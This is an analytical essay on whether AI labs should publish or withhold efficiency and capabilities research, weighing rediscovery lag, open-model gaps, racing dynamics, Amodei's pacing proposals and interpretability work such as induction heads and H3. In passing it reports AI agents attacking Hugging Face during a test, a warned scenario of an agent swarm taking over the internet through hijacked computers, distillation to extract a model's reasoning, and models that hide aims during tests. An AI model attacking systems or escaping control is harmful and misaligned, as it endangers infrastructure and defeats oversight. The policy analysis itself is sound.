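Moonshot published a similar method for its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as R1, so two Chinese companies had solved the problem within about four months of OpenAI's announcement. The rediscovery lag after R1 was close to zero for developers of their strength, since several had already rediscovered the method. The lag may have been much longer for university groups that couldn't afford to search for it, and the R1 paper probably helped them most.

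If the paper had sped up the leading developers a lot, the frontier should have started rising faster in early 2025. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models, by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. There is no obvious bend after R1. But a gain of 2.1 months would add only about 2.5 points, which is too little to detect on the index, because the 90% interval for a single model, OpenAI's o3, is more than 3 points wide.

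### The gap between open and closed models

People often judge how fast AI knowledge spreads by how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Raschka measures this lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier, and the gap will keep growing until a better open model comes out. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

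The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a smaller gap of four to seven months for slightly older open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

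How far behind open models appear depends heavily on the test. The online post *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers may be training toward the public questions, which would make the smaller estimate too low.

The leading closed labs publish little about their best methods, and their capabilities spread anyway, so a gap of three to seven months should not be attributed to published papers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhipu's open-weight model had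 strong abilities of the same kind about five months later. Heim and Pilz had predicted this pattern, in which falling costs spread a capability even if the leader shares nothing.

Open-weight developers don't publish everything either. In a report, Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which came with a full recipe for its training data, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

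Developers can also imitate a stronger model through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training their own model on them. Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent Google's Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract how it reasons. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Distillation requires access to the stronger model but not a paper, so withholding papers does nothing to stop it.

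Staff moves also spread research, but they are harder to count. Keller Jordan, the developer of Muon, joined OpenAI around the end of 2024, so OpenAI would have known about the method even if nobody had published anything more about it. Engineers who change jobs also bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed.

Having less compute should slow other developers down. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold shortfall should put Zhipu at least a year behind. It was six or seven months behind on cybersecurity, so something else made up for five months or more. Published methods, distillation and good engineers probably all contributed, but this calculation doesn't show how much each contributed.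 It's also crude, because a company's spending on compute includes the chips that serve its customers.

The next year may help separate these causes. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter US rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and stronger defenses against distillation. It suggests that the gap could widen to nine months. Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. If the gap widens while everyone publishes as much as before, chips and imitation will have mattered more than papers.

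### Would others have done it anyway?

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Some critics thought this work had made chatbots marketable and so drawn money into AI. Christiano defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023. He argued that RLHF had so far had little effect on AI companies' income, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also argued that as RLHF came to matter more, it became more certain that others would do it. He guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

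A critic in the comments disagreed. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT, which used RLHF, in late 2022. The critic argued that no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF in between except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. Christiano replied that someone would certainly have tried, and that most of ChatGPT's impact came from a stronger underlying model and from being easy for anyone to use.

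Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that the release had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that money spent directly on building general AI speeds it up more than money spent on applications. Both figures are guesses about the effect of releasing a product, not publishing a method.

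RLHF had been public for years when ChatGPT came out. Christiano and his colleagues published the basic method in 2017, and OpenAI published a version for language models in 2019. DeepMind used it for a chatbot called Sparrow, which it described two months before ChatGPT's release. Geoffrey Irving, a senior researcher on Sparrow, had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. Most of the industry adopted the method only after ChatGPT had attracted millions of users. In this case, a successful product and a staff move did more to spread RLHF than the papers had in five years.

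### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, answered Christiano in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. The post was about safety researchers who advance capabilities on purpose, but its arguments apply equally to publishing. An idea that seems obvious to its inventor may not be obvious to anyone else. Conjecture argued that research finds obvious ideas quickly only when many well-informed people compete to find them, and that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the frontier and there was little commercial pressure.

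Conjecture also objected that if every safety researcher reasons that somebody else would do the work, the small accelerations add up. This is a good argument against excusing a paper because others would soon have rediscovered its method, since how soon depends on who else is holding back. If the people most likely to rediscover a method are other researchers with the same worries, a shared rule would delay its rediscovery. The critic of RLHF made a similar argument about John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway, but the critic thought Schulman cared enough about safety that he might have been talked out of it.

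Conjecture's third argument, that a small early advance compounds into a large one, is weaker. Conjecture's graph showed a slightly higher curve reaching dangerous AI much sooner. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the "small" step on the graph equaled a third to a half of all the progress remaining before catastrophe. Under steady exponential growth, a 1.5x gain remains a 1.5x gain, and every later capability arrives the same 2.1 months earlier.

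Conjecture replied that if a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment, growing at 20% a year, it leads to far more than $2 billion after ten years. The investment would grow to about $12 billion, but if all other investment grows at the same rate, the discovery's share of all investment does not grow. For compounding to matter, the early gain has to raise the growth rate itself, as in the last column of the lag table.

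Others in the discussion considered whether such gains last. One commenter guessed that making AI look a year more advanced would bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building chips, training people and developing products all take time. A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies technological progress, said that progress did not slow down after a large advance in the group's preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies. The researcher warned that the dataset was small and the statistics not rigorous.

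Conjecture's stronger argument was that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had committed the field to ever larger general-purpose language models, and that a safer approach might otherwise have won. This fits Rethink Priorities' finding that DeepMind and Google began building such models after they saw GPT-3. If a paper changes what everyone works on, measuring its effect in months of lag misses most of it. But very few papers do that, and a paper on a faster optimizer does not.

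### The chain-of-thought example

Conjecture's main example of a useful delay was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's models, knew of the technique for a few years before it became widely known. After that, labs began training models to reason this way. Conjecture concluded that the delay had "drastically slowed down progress".

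Shah asked what evidence there was for "drastically". Another commenter doubted the whole story, arguing that the trick caught on when models became strong enough to benefit from it, around the time of Google's PaLM in 2022. The commenter said that people inside the labs had discussed it many times and that anyone would try it on a mathematics problem, so the delay had almost no effect on the arrival of powerful AI. The commenter also asked what the supposed gain was, since neither ChatGPT nor OpenAI's coding model Codex used this kind of training.

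Conjecture cited online discussions that traced the idea to AI Dungeon, and it cited PaLM as a model that Google had trained to reason in steps. It also described a second effect, in which more impressive models attract customers and investment.

The dates suggest a shorter delay than Conjecture claimed. AI Dungeon began offering GPT-3 in mid-2020, and Google researchers published their paper on chain-of-thought prompting about a year and a half later, in January 2022. But the technique has mattered far more than the skeptical commenter expected. Reasoning models such as o1 are largely models that have learned, through reinforcement learning, to write long and useful chains of thought.

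If AI Dungeon's players had written up chain-of-thought prompting properly in 2020, labs might have started on reasoning models sooner. But 32 months passed between Google publishing the technique and OpenAI releasing the o1 preview. Labs also needed stronger models and a way to reward good reasoning, which a 2020 paper would not have provided.

### Is compute the real limit?

Some people argue that withholding papers achieves little because developers are short of chips rather than ideas. The case of GPT-3 supports this argument, since Rethink Priorities concluded that lack of compute had held back other developers more than anything else. It recommended that people who want to slow the spread of AI focus on access to compute and put less effort into algorithms and data.

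This objection is a good answer to the claim that anyone with a good paper can build a frontier model, but it is weak for efficiency research, which makes up for a shortage of chips. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute gains as many months from a better method as the leader does, and is less able to run the experiments needed to find it. Such a lab could never have trained 400 models to find the Chinchilla rule, but it could read the paper. Rethink Priorities estimated that even publishing a model's training settings saves anyone copying it about 8% of the compute, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%.

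The chip shortage has also led Chinese labs to work hard on efficiency. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* explains that many open-weight models are designed to run cheaply, partly because US export restrictions limit their makers' access to advanced chips. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish much of what they learn, and developers with ten times their compute read the papers.

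A leading developer's paper mainly helps developers who are behind, but a follower's paper can lead to the next record-breaking model sooner. When Moonshot reported that Muon halved the computation needed for training, any leading lab that had not yet tested the method at scale could adopt it and train a better model than any before. If computation grows tenfold a year, that would advance the frontier by up to 3.6 months. This would still happen if the leading American labs stopped publishing entirely.

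## Is the delay worth what secrecy costs?

If a lab withholds a method that gets 1.5 times as much out of the same chips, it delays other developers by about two months at most. Supporters of the rule think the delay is worth more than what the public loses. They argue that slower progress leaves more time for safety work and that fewer strong competitors means less pressure to cut corners. They also point out that a lab can publish later but can't undo publication.

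### Time for safety work

Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and now works there, made the basic argument in 2023 in the Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help*. He wanted the world to take longer to develop very powerful AI because he thought alignment research, safety standards and protection against theft were all at an early stage, and he hoped public understanding of the risks would grow. He also feared that if money came in too fast, many incautious companies would race each other. He believed that, by default, "the fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better", though he called this a best guess.

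The value of a delay depends partly on how the extra time would be used. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compared working on the alignment risks of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the chance that something goes seriously wrong.

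If Amodei is right, a month of delay is worth much more now than it was in 2023. The delay from withholding a paper is mostly temporary, so hiding one in 2023 would probably have done little to delay a dangerous model in 2027. But in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, Amodei wrote that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers. If so, other labs' models could still lack a method hidden today when the danger arrives.

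However, secrecy delays only other developers, some of whom may be less careful than the leader. If the main danger is that the first very capable model escapes its developer's control, a leader that uses the methods it withholds usually does not delay that danger.

Two months is also very short for a government. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. But two months is about as long as the delays labs are now proposing. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days.

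### Competitors and corner-cutting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers the second premise in detail, separating the short-run effects of openness from its long-run effects. In the short run, open research mostly spreads technology that already exists. Sharing knowledge doesn't use it up, so hiding it deprives people of something that would cost almost nothing to give them. Bostrom judged the short-run effects mostly beneficial.

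Bostrom's long-run worry was competition at the time someone builds very advanced AI. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to test its system or choose a safer design that works less well. If everyone has the same science and code, leads shrink, and a developer that pauses may lose its place. Openness about science and source code, and possibly about capabilities, could then make it impossible to win the race while using any safety method that slows development or reduces performance. He thought openness about safety techniques and developers' goals was probably good in both the short and long run.

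Suppose the leading AI developer is six months ahead and needs five months to make its system safe. It can do that work and still finish first. If publishing its methods cuts the lead to four months, it can't finish the safety work without losing its lead.

In 2016 Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each team chooses how careful to be. More care slows a team down, but disaster is more likely if the winner was careless. Disaster became more likely when there were more teams, when they were more hostile to each other, and when they knew more about each other's capabilities. The last result counts somewhat against Christiano's case for sharing measurements of what AI systems can do, although the model leaves out the policymakers he mainly wanted to inform.

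Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. In his September essay, which Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that the lead of US companies over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's, limits how much democracies can slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow American ones. They learn from published techniques, but also from distillation, efficiency gains that American labs have already proved, and spying. So even if every American lab stopped publishing, the lead would grow by only part of that extra seven months.

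Pausing is also less risky for a leader when its rivals progress partly by learning from its released models. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, this fast-following gives Chinese labs about six months of progress. If American labs delayed each release by another six months, Chinese labs would have about six months' fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A leader may therefore need a smaller lead, and less secrecy, than Amodei's warning implies.

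A long lead makes anyone safer only if the leader uses it to be careful. Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy at the research group GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI.

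*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in the New Indian Express describes a newer model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The follower stops sprinting if it fears catastrophe more, but cutting its chip supply does not make it stop. Withholding papers would probably work the same way as withholding chips, slowing the follower without making it want to stop. Evidence of danger might do more to stop it, and a lab can publish that evidence without publishing any methods.

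### Publishing can't be undone

The third premise is the easiest to accept, and it gives a lab a reason to wait when it is unsure. Suppose a lab thinks that publishing a method is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, and that it will know which in a year. Publishing now is worth zero on average. If the lab waits, it can publish the method only if it turns out to be good. Even if the delay reduces the good from 10 units to 8, waiting is worth 4 units on average (half of 8).

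The calculation depends on the lab learning something during the year, the secret lasting, and the lab then publishing. OpenAI did release GPT-2 in full after nine months. But a method that makes training much cheaper becomes more profitable the longer competitors lack it, so a company has little reason to reconsider keeping it secret. If nobody does, the method stays secret until someone else finds it. Waiting also does irreversible harm, such as when cures come too late for some patients.

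### The unilateralist's curse

Once one lab publishes a result, the others can't undo it, so the most optimistic lab effectively decides for the whole field. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. It occurs when several people or groups can each take an action alone, and each relies on its own honest but imperfect judgment.

Suppose several labs independently find the same method, and publishing it would do harm worth −1 on some scale. No lab knows the true value. Each makes an estimate with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. A single lab gets this wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N labs publishes is

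1 − 0.84^N

| Labs that have the method | Chance that someone publishes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

The labs in the example are all equally careful and well-meaning. Adding labs makes the result worse only because the paper gets published if even one lab overestimates its value. If publishing were worth +1 instead, at least one of five labs would publish more than 99.9% of the time. So when labs decide independently, good papers rarely go unpublished, but harmful ones often get out.

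Requiring three of the five labs to agree before publishing would cut the chance of a mistake to about 3%. If the labs couldn't vote, each could use a wider margin and publish only when its own estimate is above about 0.8, which would bring the chance that any of the five publishes back to 16%.

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version. According to Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, the students wanted to show that copying it was easy and that withholding part of the work was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe reject researchers' common excuse for publishing a risky paper, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

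The example exaggerates the problem if labs make the same mistakes, for instance because they read the same forecasts. It also doesn't apply to a method that only one lab has, unless that lab's employees could each leak it. When any one party can block a release, the most reluctant party decides. Anthropic's right to cut METR's report gave it that kind of veto.

### The case for publishing

The strongest argument for openness is that people may die because AI arrives later. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In his 2023 post *Request*, Nate Soares of MIRI asked researchers to stop advancing AI. One reader objected that *not* advancing it was antisocial because it prolonged human misery.

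About 60 million people die each year, or five million a month. If advanced AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, each month of delay would lead to about 2.5 million deaths. With 8.3 billion people alive, a month of delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than about 0.03 percentage points. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that a safety lead at Anthropic has put that chance above 10%. At 10%, a month of delay would have to remove about one three-hundredth of the risk. If the chance were 0.1%, a month would have to remove almost a third of it, which is hard to believe.

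Bostrom raised the same issue more generally. He thought the long-run balance might depend on whether one cares mainly about people alive now or gives future generations equal weight. People alive now have a strong interest in speed because many will otherwise die before AI can help them. If future people count equally, a few months matter far less than whether the transition goes well.

A delay is also useful only if someone does safety work in the meantime. Another reader told Soares that the altruistic goal was to make alignment advance faster than capabilities, and that delay alone would not achieve it.

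Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Cryptographers publish their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warns that many flaws in AI systems may go undetected without similar transparency. Shevlane and Dafoe add that openness lets outsiders see some of what labs are working on, which they need to hold the labs to account. A lab could still let outside experts inspect a method in confidence, and they would find some of the errors, but fewer than thousands of readers would.

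Secrecy also concentrates power. If a leading developer has four private methods that each multiply efficiency by 1.5, and they combine perfectly, its budget does as much as one about five times as large. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has named two major risks of AI: loss of human control and excessive concentration of power in one person or company. Withholding research may reduce the risk of losing control but probably increases the concentration of power. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors in September but insisted that a handful of entities must not control AI and wanted open-source models to thrive.

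### Do withheld gains pile up?

Some critics of delay argue that holding gains back leads to a sudden jump later. Karnofsky describes one version of this argument, called a hardware overhang. The later developers build very powerful AI, the more chips the world will have, so people could run many more copies of it from the first day. He didn't think this was a good enough reason to speed up. He put the chance of extremely powerful AI within ten years at 10% or more, and on such a short schedule he cared more about the lack of preparation.

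Withheld methods could pile up in a similar way. Suppose five labs each have a different private method that multiplies efficiency by 1.5. If one lab obtained the other four methods and they all combined perfectly, its efficiency would rise about fivefold. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute assumed earlier, that equals more than eight months of progress. If the methods overlapped as much as those that Gundlach and colleagues tested, it would be closer to six months. Such a jump could come from a merger, theft, a government project that combined the labs, or an AI model good enough to find all the missing methods quickly.

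The argument is weaker for secrecy than for a halt to research. A lab that keeps its method private normally uses it straight away, so only the gains from combining methods build up, and some of those arrive gradually as former employees spread the methods and other labs rediscover them. Even without a jump, officials who see only published methods will underestimate how capable the best private models are, and may prepare too late.

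### A framework without attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is one of the most careful attempts to decide when publishing AI research reduces harm, but they designed it for deliberate misuse. It compares how much a paper helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. The help to attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and use it. The help to defenders depends on the same things, and also on how many people would work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security.

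Half of the framework still works if we replace the attackers with every developer who might speed up. Whether those developers would get the knowledge anyway then depends on the rediscovery lag, and how easily they could use it depends on their adoption time. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" also applies. People gain most from a paper when they can use its findings but couldn't have discovered them. For efficiency research, that describes a lab with excellent engineers but too few chips to run the necessary experiments.

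Publishing this research helps defenders less than publishing a security flaw does. A software company can repair a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user, but there is no fix for a faster pace of progress. Shevlane and Dafoe mention nuclear research, where a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. An efficient optimizer is similar, except that it would also make safety researchers' experiments cheaper. They would probably gain less than capabilities researchers, because safety projects that mostly need people to think save little when computation gets cheaper.

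When harm is unintended, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest considering careless users instead of attackers, and say that fixing the technology itself is then a key solution. This is closer to the case of a lab that races ahead without testing, but acceleration can do harm even if every lab is careful. Ten developers could each adopt a published method responsibly and together still leave regulators with two months less time. Shevlane and Dafoe explicitly left out such "structural risks", along with all the non-security benefits of science. Their framework can therefore be used to identify who would speed up after a paper comes out, but not to judge whether the speed-up is bad.

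### When the lab that withholds is also racing

When a lab keeps a method secret and uses it, the public loses the knowledge and the lab keeps the gain. These are the main choices for a lab with a new 1.5x method:

| Choice | The lab itself | Other developers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish it | Gains about two months | Gain up to about two months | Can study and check it |
| Keep it and train stronger models | Gains about two months | Gain nothing until they find it | Learns nothing |
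| The same, but show outside evaluators | Gains about two months | Gain nothing until they find it | Learns what the evaluators conclude |
| Keep it and spend the savings on safety | Gains safety research but no speed | Gain nothing until they find it | Depends on whether the lab publishes its safety work |

The argument that delay gives more time for safety best supports the last choice, and the second is the most profitable. Karnofsky suggested asking whether a company that only wanted commercial success would have made the same supposedly public-spirited decision. Keeping the method secret fails this test unless the lab also gives something up.

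Anthropic defends competing at the frontier on other grounds. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes the company's plan as a "race to the top", in which it publishes safety techniques and attracts good staff with responsible practices, pushing other companies to copy it. Amodei says this works better for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Secrecy can add to that acceleration by keeping the lab ahead and giving the others a reason to spend more to catch up. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence as well as to the top, and that by Amodei's own account it could still influence them from second place.

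Amodei can point to choices that cost Anthropic money. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* notes that they include delaying the release of the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and aggressively filtering biological information. These choices show that Anthropic will sometimes accept a loss for safety, but keeping capabilities research secret is not an example of this.

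### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei published his essay on September 12, days after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic had called in June for development to slow or pause, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition for government help with pacing development.

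The essay urged AI companies to raise their models' capabilities more slowly. Amodei gave two reasons, AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face, and proposed three steps:

1. Frontier companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
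3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae points out that the step lets others check what the company does but doesn't slow the company down. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Altman agreed the same day and promised outside evaluators at OpenAI too. The company had paused training of GPT-6 Astra for more than two weeks. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

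President Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI development because "whoever wins AI wins". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, urged developers to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the idea an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that rules of this kind would favor rich incumbents over newcomers. Withholding research has a similar effect, since newcomers have the most to learn from papers.

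Withholding research serves one part of Amodei's plan but does little for the rest. It helps preserve the democracies' lead, which he wants to keep as large as possible so that they have room to slow down. A lab can also start withholding papers by itself, whereas an agreement between competitors to slow down could break antitrust law, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains. A joint agreement to withhold papers might run into the same difficulty. But secrecy doesn't slow the lab that practices it. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before in the same weeks that Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

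Secrecy also works against the one step Anthropic took alone. Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control, and that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavorable. thezvi writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. According to KSL, McCandlish wrote on X that METR's review of Anthropic's pace was separate from the embedded evaluators, and that it showed why they were a good idea.

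Under a rule Amodei added in November, Anthropic won't use any model that advances the frontier for research that makes future models more capable until 14 days after training it. Unlike withholding papers, this would delay Anthropic itself. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check either this rule or the six-week postponement, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety work.

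### Which way the balance tips

The case for withholding is strongest when a method makes training much cheaper for any frontier model, few labs have it, and others would need a year or more to find it. It also depends on dangerous capabilities arriving before others find the method, and on someone making use of the delay. A leading lab should be able to show outside evaluators that it is using its advantage for testing and safety work. If it uses the advantage to build a stronger model instead, the only remaining reason to withhold the method is to keep it from weaker developers, and the strength of that reason depends on how much more careless they are.

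The case for publishing is stronger when others would find the method within a few months, since they would take about that long to adopt it from a paper anyway. It is also stronger when the method only makes finished models cheaper to run. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that pacing is worth its downsides, and want any policy to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI or concentrating power in a few companies. Withholding a cheaper way to run existing models slows their spread, while withholding a training method hardly affects it. Both kinds of secrecy concentrate power to some extent, so someone who fears powerful companies more than fast progress will want fewer methods kept secret.

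For results in between, a lab can set a date to review its decision when it decides. Five labs that each had the same method could also agree to follow a majority vote or an outside panel, if antitrust law allowed it. The panel would need to estimate how soon others are likely to find the method, as each lab now does for itself.

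## Safety research that also speeds up AI

A lab can't apply the rule just by sorting its papers into safety and capabilities, because some work is both. Training a chatbot to follow instructions makes it less likely to do things its user didn't want, and also makes it easier to sell. Anthropic put methods like this in a category it called alignment capabilities, between capabilities research and alignment science.

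Examples include RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns by criticizing its own answers against a list of written principles. Other examples are debate, in which two models argue and a person judges, and automated red-teaming, in which one model searches for inputs that make another misbehave. Anthropic wrote that such techniques are often economically valuable but don't have to be. A method could make models more honest and still be too inefficient to use in a product.

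Critics dispute whether RLHF was safety research at all, given the money that chatbots drew into AI. Anthropic answered in an essay that Constitutional AI and other later safety methods would have been impossible without RLHF. It added that more honest models can help with alignment research, and that commercially valuable safety methods give other developers a reason to invest in them. But in the same essay, Anthropic listed Constitutional AI among the early signs of a feedback loop that could make the arrival of advanced AI "especially swift", because the method reduced the company's need for human feedback.

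Soon after the essay came out in March 2023, a reader asked Anthropic how it decided what to publish. Anthropic had not released the first version of Claude to the public, and the reader assumed that much of Claude's usefulness came from RLHF and similar methods. If so, Anthropic had already withheld some alignment capabilities work because of its side effects, although its stated policy covered only capabilities research. The reader also wondered whether some interpretability research should stay private.

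### Induction heads

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic hopes researchers will one day be able to inspect a model the way programmers review code, and so catch one that behaves well in tests but has other aims. Anthropic counts this work as alignment science, the category that seems furthest from making models more capable.

Anthropic's best-known early finding concerned in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from the text in front of it without any change to its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a simple circuit that does this. Suppose a story introduces Ingrid Solberg and later mentions "Ingrid" again, and treat each name as one token. The circuit has two parts:

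1. In an early layer, an attention head (one of the units that compare tokens) adds to each token a record of the token before it. "Solberg" now carries the information that it followed "Ingrid".
2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the new "Ingrid" with these records, finds the token that followed "Ingrid" last time, and makes "Solberg" the likely next word.

Anthropic's researchers found that induction heads form at the point in training when in-context learning suddenly improves. They suspected that similar circuits account for most in-context learning in large models, though they called their evidence preliminary and indirect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in-context learning worsened when researchers removed induction heads from small models. The mechanism is more complicated in large models.

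### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work of attention, so researchers have long wanted a cheaper substitute. A state space model keeps a running summary of fixed size, called the state, and updates it after each token:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the current token's data, x_i is the state and y_i is the output. A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that the model learns in training and then applies unchanged to every token. The amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, but in 2022 these models were clearly worse than Transformers at predicting language.

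*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to find out why state space models did worse than attention at language modeling. In the induction test, a model reads 30 symbols and must recall which one followed a special marker earlier on. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must give the number that goes with "a". The paper cites Anthropic's work for the claim that such skills explain most in-context learning. Two existing state space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did badly on the tests, so the team built a new layer, H3, to pass both.

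The table gives the percentage of correct answers from models with two layers. The last column instead gives the perplexity of models with 12 layers and about 125 million weights on ordinary web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
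| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention (Transformer) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | | | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | | | 19.6 |

H3 chains two state space models together with multiplications:

output = Q × SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three different transformations of the input. To recall that "a" goes with 3, the first model (SSM_shift) keeps the last few tokens, so it still holds the "a" when the 3 arrives. Multiplying by V then passes the 3 to the second model (SSM_diag) only because "a" came first. The second model stores the 3 for the rest of the text, and multiplying by Q outputs it only when the current token is "a" again. Like the early attention head in Anthropic's circuit, the first step links a token to the one before it.

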